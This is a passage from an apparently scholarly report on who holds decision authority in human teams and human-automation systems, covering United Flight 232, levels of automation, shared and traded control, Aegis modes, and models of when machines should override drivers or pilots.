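The arrangement is weaker when several organisations respond and none has authority over the others. Under the system's unified command, agencies work together but each keeps its own authority and accountability, so no one has the attending's right to step in. For *Introducing a Fragmentation Perspective on Coordination in Crisis Management*, Wolbers, Boersma and Groenewegen watched fire, medical and police commanders coordinate during emergencies. They conclude that ambiguity and discontinuity are normal in such work, and that commanders often cannot achieve the single coherent plan that most theories of coordination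 call for.

Hurricane Katrina killed 1,833 people in 2005 and caused an estimated $125 billion of damage. Four separate command structures operated after the storm, and *Naturalistic observations of multiteam interaction networks* (2023) links part of the toll to failures of coordination among them. That is plausible, but nobody can say how many deaths better coordination would have prevented.

Official accounts of incident command may also describe crews as more orderly than they are. After a major chemical fire at Moerdijk in the Netherlands, the Dutch fire service reviewed its response and found that crews did not follow the command structure in its teaching materials. That finding led to a series of experiments with different types of command, according to NIPV's *Situational incident command in the fire service*.

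### The fourth pilot on United Airlines Flight 232

On 19 July 1989, the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart between Denver and Chicago. Debris cut all three hydraulic systems, so the pilots could not move any of the surfaces that steer the aircraft. The first officer, William Records, was flying and said he could not control the plane. The captain, Alfred Haynes, took over, found that his controls did not work either, and levelled the wings by reducing power on one of the two remaining engines. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1990), the manufacturer, the regulator and the airline had all thought this failure too unlikely to need a procedure.

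The captain, first officer and flight engineer had flown together six times in the previous 90 days, although writers often use the flight as an example of a quick-forming team. The newcomer was Dennis Fitch, an off-duty pilot in first class whose job was to train and check other DC-10 pilots. Fitch sent an offer of help through a flight attendant, and Haynes accepted immediately.

Fitch reached the cockpit about 13 minutes after the engine failed. Haynes told him that they had no controls and, within 20 seconds of his arrival, sent him back to the cabin to look at the wings. Fitch returned, reported what he had seen and asked for instructions, and Haynes put him on the throttles. More power on one side turned the aircraft, and changing the power on both sides made it climb or descend, although a manoeuvre could take 20 to 40 seconds to take full effect. Fitch needed both hands for this,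 which left the captain and first officer free for everything else.

The decision rights divided as follows:

| Right | Who held it on Flight 232 |
|---|---|
| Frame the options | The four pilots, with controllers suggesting airports; the airline's engineers could tell them nothing new |
| Propose | Anyone in the cockpit; the airline also asked about landing at Lincoln, Nebraska, but too late to affect the decision |
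| Decide | Haynes |
| Execute | Fitch on the throttles; Haynes and Records on the flight controls, which had no effect; the flight engineer dumping fuel |
| Monitor | Fitch inspected the wings and the flight engineer the tail; controllers followed the aircraft's position |
| Object | Any of the pilots |
| Take over | Haynes, who had already taken the controls from Records |

Haynes asked for advice freely. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Cockpit Transcript Details Last Minutes of DC-10*, he asked whether anybody had an idea about lowering the landing gear, listened to the discussion and then lowered it on Fitch's advice. About five minutes later someone, probably Fitch, said he wished they hadn't. Haynes also decided to continue towards a closed runway because the aircraft was lined up with it and could hardly turn left.

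Haynes gave Fitch a vital task but went on directing the crew himself, so this was not dynamic delegation. Still, the task gave Fitch power that his position did not. Eighteen seconds before impact, Haynes told him to close the throttles. Fitch refused, because the difference in thrust between the engines was keeping the aircraft from turning out of control. He had no authority to overrule the captain, but he was operating the only controls that worked, and there was no time to argue or swap places.

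It is hard to say who was right. Closing the throttles might have reduced the impact speed or rolled the aircraft over sooner, but there was too little time left for a change of power to take full effect. The NTSB praised the whole crew and faulted neither man.

The aircraft broke up when it hit the runway, and 184 of the 296 people on board survived. The investigators saw the pilots' interaction as a sign of the value of CRM training. Haynes (1991) agreed in *The Crash of United Flight 232*. The four pilots had 103 years of flying experience between them, but none had practised landing an aircraft in this condition, so Haynes saw no reason why the captain should know more about it than the other three.

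Pilots who later tried the landing in a simulator could not learn to do it reliably, and the investigators called touching down at a chosen point and speed "a highly random event". The Flight Safety Foundation reports that Haynes also gave luck much of the credit for getting the aircraft to respond at all. The case shows that a captain can give an outsider a useful job within seconds, but we can't tell from it how many lives this saved, because there was no comparable flight without someone in Fitch's role.

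### What quick crews depend on

Standard procedures remove most of the early decisions. Trauma teams follow a published manual for roughly the first ten minutes, starting with the airway, then breathing, then circulation. Nobody has to persuade a stranger to begin there, and a senior doctor can leave these steps to a resident. The crew of Flight 232 coped without a procedure for the problem itself, but they still knew what a captain, a first officer and a flight engineer do. Ishak (2012), in *Time Out*, similarly found that training gives fire crews, police tactical units and surgical teams a "structured yet flexible" roadmap, and that it both encourages and discourages improvisation.

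Clearly understood roles matter most when people are missing or new. DeChurch, Burke and colleagues (2010) point out in *A historiometric analysis of leadership in mission critical multiteam environments* that volunteer groups bring valuable help to a disaster but can cause disorganisation because they often don't know the standard procedures. They found a related difficulty in the joint civilian and military reconstruction teams in Afghanistan and Iraq, which had no settled rules about who was in charge of what. Fitch avoided the volunteers' problem because he knew the aircraft and let the captain assign his work.

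People also need to see when the lead passes to someone else. Residents in the trauma unit described a fellow or attending coming up to their shoulder or starting to speak more, after which everyone treated that person as the leader. If a handover went unnoticed, a team could follow two plans or none.

Finally, a senior has to be free to watch, and this is the condition most likely to fail on a busy night. An attending with two patients has to decide whether to trust the fellow alone for the next ten minutes. With ten patients, the next most senior person available takes the lead. The unit's experienced nurses partly make up for this, because they keep watching when the surgeons can't. A trauma unit that delegated in the same way without such nurses might well get worse results.

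### How far the evidence goes

The trauma-centre study gives good evidence of how the lead moves but only weak evidence on whether moving it helps patients. Klein and colleagues saw few conflicts or errors, but they had no medical training, stood about ten feet from the bed and relied mostly on interviews. They looked for what the teams had in common and did not compare better teams with worse ones. They also studied only one centre, among the best and busiest in the country, and its results might be due more to its nurses or its caseload than to dynamic delegation. They do not claim that the system they observed is the best one for trauma care.

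Quantitative work supports parts of the account. Yun, Faraj and Sims (2005) found that directive leadership of trauma teams was more effective when injuries were severe or the team was inexperienced, while giving members more freedom worked better when injuries were milder or the team was experienced. Much the same conditions prompt attendings to step in or stand back. But their research predated the trauma-centre study and concerned leadership styles, so it did not test whether passing the lead between posts of different rank works better than leaving it with one person.

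DeChurch and colleagues compiled 110 critical incidents from written accounts of disaster response and reconstruction, and classed 55 of them as mainly about leadership. These figures suggest which problems the writers of those accounts thought important, but they don't measure how often each problem occurs or how much harm it does.

Greer and colleagues found that hierarchy does more harm when a team's membership keeps changing or its ranking is open to change. Trauma teams change constantly, but nobody disputes that an attending outranks a fellow, and a resident who resents the arrangement will leave within weeks. A fixed ranking of posts may therefore protect a changing team from some of the conflict that hierarchy causes elsewhere, although nobody appears to have tested this directly.

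A team that has to invent its procedures probably needs something other than dynamic delegation, which assumes that the senior person knows best. With a new operation, there may be nobody in the room who knows best. Edmondson, Bohmer and Pisano (2001), whose work Klein and colleagues discuss, studied cardiac surgery teams learning a new operation and found that they benefited when leaders played down differences in status and made it safe to speak up.

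## Levels of automation and the sharing and trading of control

An attending physician can hand the lead to a fellow and take it back two minutes later because both can see the patient and each other. Pilots also hand work to an autopilot and take it back several times in a flight, but the autopilot's designers fixed the terms of these exchanges in advance. Engineers have tried to describe such terms since the 1970s, most often with a numbered scale.

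### Ten levels and the last word

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. They used a ten-level scale to grade how much of this work a computer could do itself. The first two columns below follow Sheridan's simplified 1992 version of the scale, as reproduced by Inagaki (2003) in *Adaptive Automation*. The last column is not part of the scale.

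| Level | What the computer does | If the human does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Nothing happens |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Nothing happens |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Nothing happens |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The computer acts |
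| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | The computer acts |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked | The computer acts |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the human | The computer acts |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the human | The computer acts |

According to Inagaki, the human has final authority only up to level 5. If the human does not respond, the action does not happen at level 5 or below, but it goes ahead at level 6 or above.

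The boundary is a little less clear than this suggests, because at level 6 a human who objects in time still prevails and so formally keeps final authority. How much that authority matters in practice depends on how long the human has to veto and what else they are doing. A captain with ten minutes to veto a diversion would still be in charge in practice, but a captain with two seconds might not be. Inagaki's example of level 6 is a combat aircraft system that warns of a collision with the ground and takes control if the pilot does not respond.

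### Four functions within one decision

It is hard to assign a single level of automation to a whole job, because a computer may do most of one part and none of another. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides the work into four functions, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out.

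For the airliner over the sea with a passenger who has chest pain, acquiring information means collecting the weather, the state of the runways and the fuel on board. Computers can do nearly all of this, and they can also filter what they collect. On some aircraft, for example, an engine fire during takeoff does not ring the bell until the aircraft has climbed to about 400 feet. This spares the pilots a distraction at a bad moment, but it also means that designers have decided in advance what the pilots will hear.

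Analysis turns the data into information the crew can use, such as the fuel that would remain on arrival at each airport. Decision selection is the choice of airport. Software that shows a shortlist works at about level 3, and software that recommends one airport works at level 4. Once the captain has chosen, the pilot flying can enter the new route and let the autopilot follow it. The diversion is therefore highly automated before and after the decision, which a human makes.

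Inagaki reports that a committee of the US National Research Council recommended much the same pattern for air traffic control. It wanted extensive automation in acquiring and analysing information, with human controllers making the decisions, apart from certain decision aids then under development. Pilots would carry out the decisions, largely through their autopilots.

Automation can carry out an action without taking the decision away from anyone. In 1995 the pilots of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, responded to a ground warning by applying maximum thrust, but they had left the speed brakes extended and the aircraft crashed. Inagaki argues that the aircraft could have retracted the brakes automatically, since a pilot is unlikely to want full thrust and speed brakes together. The pilots had already decided to climb, so the automation would only have completed the action.

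Analysis is harder to keep separate from selection. The red runway warnings in the diversion experiment were only analysis, but they influenced some pilots' choices.

### Sharing and trading

Levels of automation describe how much the computer does. A separate distinction is whether the human and computer share control, working on one function at the same time, or trade it, passing the function back and forth so that only one of them has it at any moment.

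Inagaki divides the sharing of control into extension, relief and partition. Extension lets one party do more than it could alone, as power steering does for a driver. On some aircraft, the pilot can likewise extend the autopilot by adding force to the controls when its manoeuvre seems too weak. Relief makes the human's task less tiring, as when a lane-keeping system nudges the steering towards the middle of the lane. In partition, each party handles a separate part of the task, as when a driver steers while the computer controls the speed. Human crews also partition work. On Flight 232, Fitch worked the throttles while Haynes and Records tried the flight controls.

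Pilots routinely trade control of the flight path with automation. They usually manage both direction and height during takeoff, often leave height to automation in the climb, and hand over both in the cruise. During the descent they may take back one or the other. If trading were impossible, designers would have to assign direction and height each permanently to either pilots or automation, and Inagaki finds none of the four possible arrangements practical. Dynamic delegation in the trauma unit is also trading, because only one doctor leads at a time.

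Researchers still dispute whether shared or traded control suits drivers better, and *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) presents the question as a debate. Sharing keeps the driver engaged in the task, which should make a sudden takeover easier. But when the driver and the automation steer together, each may misestimate how much the other is contributing. A clean trade leaves no doubt about who has control, provided that both register it.

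### When a function should change hands

Inagaki describes a crew that has prepared for an automatic landing when strong winds force a controller to send them to the opposite end of the runway. That approach crosses mountains and has no equipment for automatic landing, so they have to disconnect the autopilot and fly by hand when they are busiest. Control passes from the machine to the humans, but nobody has timed the change to suit their workload.

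Adaptive automation moves functions between operator and machine according to a rule about the situation or the operator's condition. The rule is a working agreement, set in advance, about which crew member does what under which conditions. Designers can base it on critical events, measurements of the operator, or a model of the operator.

A critical-event rule hands a function to the automation when a specified event occurs, such as the approach of a missile. It is the simplest rule to build, because the system only has to detect the event. How much say the human keeps depends on the logic used. Under emergency logic, the automation starts without asking for approval, which Inagaki places at level 7 or higher. Under executive logic, it prepares everything and waits for approval, as at level 5. The rule's drawback is that an event is only a rough guide to workload, since the same emergency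 may overwhelm one operator and barely trouble another.

Measuring the operator directly deals with that problem. The system might monitor heart rate, pupil size or performance, and reassign tasks to keep the workload reasonable. But some people would object to wearing sensors or being watched all day, and the sensors may react to passing fluctuations. A drop in performance also appears only after the operator has needed help.

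A model of the operator may give earlier warning. One type compares a pilot's actions with known procedures, looks for a plan that would explain any actions that don't match, and flags those it can't explain as possible errors. The automation that Shively and colleagues consider for taking over from a pilot would need a model of this type. Other models estimate whether tasks are waiting for the operator's attention or competing for the same mental resources. Inagaki cites an experiment by Kaber and Riley (1999) in which worsening performance on a secondary task served as an early sign that someone needed help with the primary task. All these models are difficult to get right.

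Designers also have to decide who applies the rule. The laboratory experiments that Inagaki reviews gave mixed results. In one, people managed resources more efficiently when they could choose for themselves whether to automate a separate tracking task. In another, letting the computer make the switch seemed better when workload could jump without warning. Tired people were also less likely to turn on automation when they should have. Rouse, an engineer who developed the idea of adaptive aiding in the 1970s, thought this might be because anyone with enough spare attention to instruct and supervise an aid could probably do the task without one. Inagaki has since argued mathematically that authority should sometimes pass to the machine.

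The best level can also depend on the designer's goal. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki (2001) simulated the response to a ruptured steam generator tube in a nuclear power station at levels 5, 6 and 7. Level 6 gave the shortest expected time to complete the task, but level 7 put the least mental load on the operators.

### Modes on a warship

Aegis, the combat system on US Navy cruisers and destroyers, links a ship's radar and computers to its weapons. NAVSEA, the Navy command responsible for ships and their systems, describes the system's core as rapid reaction and automation that reduces dependence on operators. The crew controls much of this automation through doctrine statements, which define what the system does automatically when a target meets set conditions.

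Inagaki lists three operating modes, taken from a 1992 report. In manual mode, an operator has full control. In "automatic special" mode, the system handles weapon delivery, but an operator must press the fire button. In fully automated mode, the system defends the ship without an operator intervening, because an attack may leave too little time to do so. Automatic special mode is close to level 5, and fully automated mode is at level 7 or above.

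People still make decisions in the fully automated mode, but they make them earlier, when they write the conditions and select the mode. Those decisions may be hours old by the time a missile appears. The mode names therefore indicate who acts at the moment of firing, but not who decided what would count as a target.

Reports of real engagements can be even less clear. The destroyer USS Thomas Hudner faced attack drones in June 2025 during its deployment to defend Israel. According to Naval News' *Suicide Drones Closed Within a Mile of U.S. Destroyer Defending Israel* (2026), the ship's combat management system "decided to engage" the last drone with a five-inch gun, and the third shot hit it only a few hundred feet away. That wording could describe either a fully automated defence or a system that selected the gun while a sailor pressed the button.

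### What one number leaves out

The ten levels differ in several respects, so they are not equal steps along one line. From level 2 to level 4, the computer does more of the framing and proposing. From level 5 to level 7, the right to decide passes to the computer. From level 7 to level 9, only what the human is told changes, which affects the human's ability to monitor. The scale includes a veto at one level but otherwise says little about who may object or take over.

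Two systems at the same level of automation can give a crew very different amounts of time to decide. Inagaki places the advice from an aircraft's collision-avoidance system at level 4, because pilots can disregard it if they are certain it is wrong. Otherwise, they should begin the manoeuvre within five seconds. A recommended diversion airport is also at level 4, but the captain can think about it for several minutes.

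Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, avoid this by treating authority as specific to each action. For each activity in a research team that includes AI systems, they record who does the work and, separately, who may propose, approve, execute, redirect or stop it. For instance, an AI critic might find a flaw in an experiment but lack the authority to halt it. Controlling which options appear also counts as influence in their account, though a level number would not show it.

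A level of automation also doesn't establish who is responsible for the outcome. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* lists this among the objections discussed by David Kaber, an engineer who has devised his own levels.

Some practitioners have given up on defined levels of automation after trying them. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, cite a 2013 US aviation report on airlines that had written rigid level definitions into their policies. Pilots can switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight management computer on separately and in many combinations, which did not fit a single scale of levels. Several airlines dropped the definitions and let pilots use whatever combination suited the situation. At an oil-drilling workshop in 2014, a speaker asked whether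 anyone found levels useful, and nobody said yes.

A more basic objection is that a level describes how work is divided but not how the parties depend on each other. For this reason, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, call levels an insufficient basis for designing complex teams. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, list the usefulness of levels as a myth. Bradshaw and colleagues understand autonomy as having at least two dimensions: how well a machine can manage without help, and how free it is from outside control. A machine can have a lot of one and little of the other, which is presumably dangerous when it is free to act but can't manage without help.

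### Designing for interdependence

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, turned the objection into a design method. They define interdependence as the relationships parties use to manage their dependencies in joint work. A hard dependency must be met for the work to get done, as when a robot needs help lifting something too heavy for it. A soft dependency is an opportunity to do the work better, as when a colleague mentions that it has started to rain. Johnson and colleagues suspect that great teams often differ from good ones in how well they manage soft dependencies.

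Their main tool is the interdependence analysis table. The designer breaks the job into tasks and lists the knowledge, skills and abilities that each one requires. For each way of dividing the job, one column rates the party that would perform the task, and further columns rate what others could contribute. The colours mean different things in the two kinds of column:

| Colour | For the performer | For a supporting team member |
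|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do the task | Could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with perfect reliability | Could make it more reliable |
| Orange | Has some ability, but not enough | Can supply something the performer must have |
| Red | Has no ability | Cannot help |

The designer then chooses which relationships to support and works out what each party must be able to see and predict about the other, and what it must be able to direct the other to do. A robot that sometimes misjudges whether it can drive over an obstacle would be rated yellow for that task, and a remote operator who could judge better would be rated yellow as a supporter. For the operator to help, the robot must reliably ask for help, the operator must see the obstacle, and the robot must act on the answer.

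Johnson and colleagues used the method in a 2013 competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Twenty-six teams from eight countries operated a simulated humanoid robot that had to walk over rough ground, connect a hose and drive a car. Signals took at least half a second to arrive, and DARPA limited data to encourage autonomous robots. Johnson's team accepted a penalty for using more data so that its operator could stay involved. It came first with 52 points, and the runner-up had 39.

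A win in a competition is not a controlled test, since the teams also differed in skill and software. Johnson and colleagues concede that a creative designer could have built the same features without their method. Their attempt to automate part of the hose task is more instructive. They recorded a successful grasp and had the robot replay it. The robot could not check its grip, and the recording gave the operator no chance to check it either, so the attempts kept failing. Letting the operator step through the recording helped, but any failure still meant starting again. The version that worked let the operator alter, repeat or skip each step.

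The team used 50 of these recordings over its five hose runs in the competition. Half ran without intervention and eight failed, but the operator recovered from all eight. Only the improved version got the hose connected, though it would probably count as less automated than the original on a scale of automation levels.

The same analysis would have found the weakness in the diversion software's advice to land at Hanover. The software would be red for judging the traffic there, and the pilots would be orange as supporters. But most of the pilots who saw only recommendations overlooked the traffic, even though Zhang and colleagues had explained what information the software used. Identifying what a person needs to contribute does not ensure that they contribute it. A prompt about traffic beside the recommendation might have helped more than the explanation beforehand.

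### Whether levels are worth keeping

According to Jamieson and Skraaning, Kaber accepts many of the criticisms but would keep levels because they are useful and researchers have nothing better to offer designers. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that a model that predicts badly is not useful, and that the lack of a replacement is a poor reason to keep using it. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) defends the model he helped create and argues that simplifying it in some respects and elaborating it in others would meet some of Kaber's concerns.

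Much of this dispute is about prediction. Endsley's *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) describes a conundrum: as a system becomes more autonomous and reliable, its operators know less about what is going on and are less likely to take over successfully. The paper still treats the level of automation as one of the main design choices. In *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation*, Endsley sets the level separately for each function and allows it to change over time.

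Jamieson and Skraaning examined the studies behind such predictions. A review by Onnasch and colleagues (2014) had combined 18 of them, but only four had used anyone other than students. To these four, Jamieson and Skraaning added an experiment with licensed nuclear operators in a realistic simulator. Performance of the main task in normal conditions improved with more automation in one of the five studies, worsened in one and showed no relationship in three. The nuclear operators also understood the situation better with more automation, the opposite of what the conundrum implies.

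Five studies of different tasks cannot show that levels have no consistent effect on professionals, but they do suggest that a cockpit designer should not rely on results from students with a few hours' training. This evidence counts against using levels to predict performance. Levels also have a more modest use, which is to specify what a machine will do. Someone has to decide what happens if the human does not answer, and assigning a level to a particular function makes the designer decide it, whereas filling in an interdependence table does not.

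van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026), in *Designing by Degree*, try to make levels more useful by joining them to a model of the decision cycle, in which people observe, orient themselves, decide and act. They work at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, and their example is a fleet of uncrewed naval boats. They start from an eight-level NASA scale that already used the cycle, give each level a name, and mark whether the human is in the loop, on it or out of it.

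Van Tuijn and colleagues first designed two arrangements, each using a single level of automation throughout. At level 4, the automation proposes tasks and the human selects one. At level 6, the human sets goals and the automation generates and carries out the tasks, which the human can override only once they have begun. Two naval experts tried both in a scenario that became steadily more urgent, and neither arrangement was clearly better. The researchers then designed a mixture with more automation in observing and orienting. The automation ranked proposals for the human to decide on, and it needed human approval for dangerous actions but not for routine manoeuvres. After two further experts evaluated this design, the researchers concluded that the best level depended on the stage of the cycle. The trials suggest a design, but four experts are too few to establish that it works. The researchers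 also warn that changing modes could confuse operators about who is in control.

At their level 4, the automation goes ahead with its own proposal if the human does not select a task within a set time. That is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where Inagaki thinks the human no longer has final authority. Yet van Tuijn and colleagues describe the human as in the loop, and in one of their designs an action counts as "human-approved" even if it starts because the time for a veto ran out. Planners can also lock critical tasks to this mode before a mission, but the lock would not require anyone to approve them, so a commander who wanted explicit approval would have to check whether the system acts without a response.

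## Final authority when there are only seconds to decide

An automated system that waits for approval does nothing if the approval never comes. On a calm flight this does little harm, because the crew can approve the action a minute later. But a fighter pilot who has blacked out in a dive can't approve anything and may crash in less than a minute. Since the late 1980s, researchers have disagreed about whether people should keep final authority, the right to override the machine, in emergencies that last only seconds.

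### The argument for human authority

Billings (1991), in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a NASA report for designers, airlines and pilots, argues that humans should keep final authority. Inagaki also credits the principle to David Woods, who published a version of it in 1989.

Billings assumes that pilots will remain ultimately responsible for the safety of a flight. They can fulfill that responsibility only if they have the authority to do whatever it requires, and US regulations give the captain almost unlimited authority for this purpose. Billings concludes that the human must be in command, and treats this as an axiom of civil aviation.

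Several requirements follow from the axiom. Pilots cannot command an operation unless they are involved in it, either by flying or by managing whoever or whatever is flying. To be involved, they need information about how the flight is going. They also have to monitor the automation because it can fail. The automation must be predictable, because pilots will recognise a failure only if they know how it normally behaves. Billings adds that the automation should monitor the pilots, since they can fail too, and that each needs information about the other's intent.

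Billings's case that a flight is safer with a human in command relies on the human ability to handle surprises. Aircraft and their automation sometimes fail in ways that nobody foresaw, as the DC-10 on Flight 232 did. People can pick out a signal from noise, reason under uncertainty and draw analogies with past experience. Billings thought computers could respond to new situations only in narrow, well-understood domains. AI models have since weakened that comparison considerably, but the systems that take over from pilots and drivers in an emergency still mostly do one narrow job.

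Warnings that leave the action to the pilot also have a good record. Ground proximity warning systems alert the crew but do not fly the escape manoeuvre. Billings reports that crashes of airworthy aircraft into the ground declined sharply after airliners began carrying these systems in 1975.

Billings concedes that designers must automate a task if it is so urgent that people may be unable to do it effectively and the designers can't simplify it.

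### Inagaki and Sheridan's objection

In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) argue that such urgent cases undermine the general rule. A person with full authority may fail to notice a danger, misunderstand it or misjudge what will happen next. Even someone who understands the situation may not have time to act. Formal authority doesn't help in any of these cases, and Inagaki and Sheridan doubt that it is wise to hold people responsible for an accident just because they had authority.

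In *Situation-Adaptive Responsibility Allocation for Human-Centered Automation*, Inagaki (1995) argued that the division of responsibility in large, complex systems should change with the situation. Researchers later concluded that a machine should sometimes take authority temporarily, on its own initiative.

The two sides are closer than they seem. Billings thinks of automation as a tool that the pilot directs, and a pilot who switches on an emergency system before takeoff has, in a sense, directed it. But the pilot does not decide when the emergency has arrived. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether a machine may make that judgement, which depends on how often it would be right when the human is wrong, and on how much harm its mistakes would do.

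Inagaki and Sheridan work this out for two kinds of human error, using car drivers as their example. A driver may fail to do something necessary, such as braking, or may start to do something dangerous, such as moving into an occupied lane.

### Warning the driver or braking automatically

Suppose the car in front brakes hard and the driver behind does not react. A computer could sound a warning or apply the brakes itself. In both designs, it intervenes only if it detects danger in the traffic and then finds that the driver is not already braking.

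Inagaki and Sheridan write U for unsafe traffic and S for safe traffic. A means the driver is taking the necessary action, and NA means the driver is taking no action. The same letters in quotation marks stand for the computer's conclusions, which may be wrong. P("U"|U) is the probability that the computer recognises unsafe traffic as unsafe, and P("NA"|NA) that it recognises an inactive driver as inactive. P(IA|warning) is the probability that a warned driver initiates action to deal with the danger.

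When the traffic is unsafe and the driver is inactive, the chances of preventing the accident are:

- with a warning: P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA) × P(IA|warning)
- with automatic braking: P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA)

For illustration, suppose these three probabilities are 0.99, 0.98 and 0.8. The warning then prevents the accident with probability 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.8 = 0.776, and automatic braking prevents it with probability 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.970. Automatic braking can never do worse on this measure, because the warning can fail in the same ways and also fails if the driver does not respond.

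The comparison changes when the computer mistakes safe traffic for unsafe. It then gives a needless warning or makes a needless emergency stop, and the probability is the same for both, P("U"|S) × P("NA"|NA). But the emergency stop is worse, because the car behind might hit the braking car. Inagaki and Sheridan don't take the comparison further, though a little algebra would show when the harm from needless stops outweighs the benefit.

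Let q be the share of occasions on which the traffic is unsafe and the driver inactive, and s the share on which the traffic is safe and the driver is not braking. Let C be the cost of an accident, and D the extra cost of a needless stop over a needless warning. Per occasion, automatic braking avoids additional accidents worth

q × P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA) × (1 − P(IA|warning)) × C

and adds costs from false braking of

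s × P("U"|S) × P("NA"|NA) × D.

The factor P("NA"|NA) appears in both expressions and cancels. A warning is therefore the better choice when

P("U"|S) > (q/s) × (C/D) × P("U"|U) × (1 − P(IA|warning)).

Suppose there is one dangerous occasion with an inactive driver for every 10,000 safe ones, and an accident is 1,000 times as bad as D. With the earlier probabilities, the right-hand side is 0.0001 × 1,000 × 0.99 × 0.2, or about 0.02. Automatic braking is better if the computer misreads fewer than about 2% of safe situations. If drivers responded to 95% of warnings instead of 80%, the limit would fall to about 0.5%.

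These inputs are invented, but the formula shows what the choice depends on. Automatic braking helps most when people are unlikely to respond and accidents are very severe, and it loses its advantage if dangerous moments are rare and the sensors are poor. Most drivers would probably switch the system off before the limit, however, because at a 2% error rate the car would make about 1,000 needless stops for each additional accident it prevented.

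An automatic braking system can also wait longer before acting than a warning system can, because the brakes need much less time to respond than a driver does. Waiting lets the computer collect more evidence and so make fewer false interventions.

The model assumes that the computer's two checks fail independently and that the brakes work when commanded. It also treats the driver's response to warnings as fixed, although people tend to ignore a system that often gives false alarms.

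*Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety* (Inagaki, 2005) describes another computer simulation, in which Inagaki and Furukawa modelled a driver who becomes less vigilant as automatic speed control keeps working well. They compared an alert alone, an alert followed by automatic braking if the driver did not respond, and an alert with automatic braking at the same moment. The alert alone led to significantly more accidents than either form of automatic braking. The result depends on the model's assumptions about how drivers lose vigilance.

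### Deciding whether to stop a takeoff

In a car, the machine's advantage depends mainly on whether the driver is paying attention. Pilots are certainly paying attention during takeoff, but the right decision can change within a second.

If an engine fails on the runway, the pilots must either stop or take off and make an emergency landing. They should stop if the aircraft is below a speed called V1 and continue if it is at or above it. They calculate V1 for each takeoff from the aircraft's weight, the runway and the conditions. They have only one or two seconds to notice the alert, interpret it, decide and begin stopping the aircraft.

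In Inagaki's mathematical model of this decision, the engine sensor can give false alerts, and the pilot may judge an alert correctly, judge it wrongly or hesitate. A pilot who hesitates may then follow a policy of either trusting or distrusting the alert. Mistakes can lead to an unnecessary stop, an inappropriate takeoff followed by dumping fuel and landing, or a stop begun so late that the aircraft runs off the end of the runway.

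Inagaki compared the expected loss when a computer decides with the expected loss when a pilot does:

| When the alert comes | Who can still begin stopping by V1 | Whose decision has the lower expected loss | Who should have authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far below V1 | Pilot or computer | The pilot's, or they are equal | Pilot |
| Below V1 but close to it | Computer, or a pilot who does not hesitate | Either, depending on the situation | Depends on the situation |
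| Almost at V1 | Computer only | Either, depending on the situation | Depends on the situation |
| Almost at V1, but later still | Neither | The computer's, or they are equal | Computer |

Far below V1, the pilot should decide, even though pilots can be slow or mistaken, probably because there is still time to recognise a false alert, which an automatic system would act on. By the last row, the rule is to continue whether or not the engine has failed. The computer can do so immediately, while a pilot who hesitates or misreads the alert may try to stop with too little runway left. In all four cases, a hesitating pilot who distrusts the alert does at least as well as one who trusts it, probably because a late attempt to stop is so dangerous.

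The result depends partly on what the pilots see, so it does not mean that computers should take over every fast takeoff decision. An "Engine failure" message means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to combine the message with the aircraft's speed. If the display shows "Go" or "Abort" instead, the model gives pilot and computer the same expected loss in the last case. Some of the reasons for giving the computer authority are therefore reasons to improve the display.

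Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999), in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, found experimentally that "Go" and "Abort" messages worked better than an engine-failure caution. But such messages are "time-fragile", because advice to abort may be right when it appears but wrong by the time the pilot acts on it.

The same three researchers ran another experiment in 1999 to test whether a better display is enough. They used a simulator of a twin-engine aircraft and varied the display, the timing of the alert and who had authority. In one mode the human always decided, while in the other the computer could continue the takeoff itself if it calculated that a human could not begin to stop before V1. The clearer messages helped people decide correctly, but some aircraft still ran off the runway when humans had full authority, whereas none did when the computer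 could take over.

The absence of overruns in the second mode is not very surprising, since the computer intervened specifically to prevent late stops. Some people still overran with a message telling them what to do, which is more informative because it suggests that time was a problem as well as interpretation. The experiment does not establish that the computer would be right in every real takeoff. As Inagaki notes, a fire, a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce symptoms like those of an engine failure. A system that continued the takeoff in an aircraft too damaged to fly could cause the kind of accident that Billings wants a human there to prevent.

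### Hard and soft protection

A machine can take over and still let the human overrule it. *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour* (Inagaki, 2011) distinguishes hard protection, which the human cannot override, from soft protection, which the human can.

Inagaki and Sheridan illustrate the difference between hard and soft protection with a driver who is about to change lanes without noticing a faster car coming up from behind. The computer has to detect the driver's intention, perhaps from more frequent glances at the side mirror, and then check whether the lane is safe. Under hard protection, it ignores the driver's steering for a while. Under soft protection, it makes the wheel slightly stiffer, but the driver can still change lanes by pushing harder.

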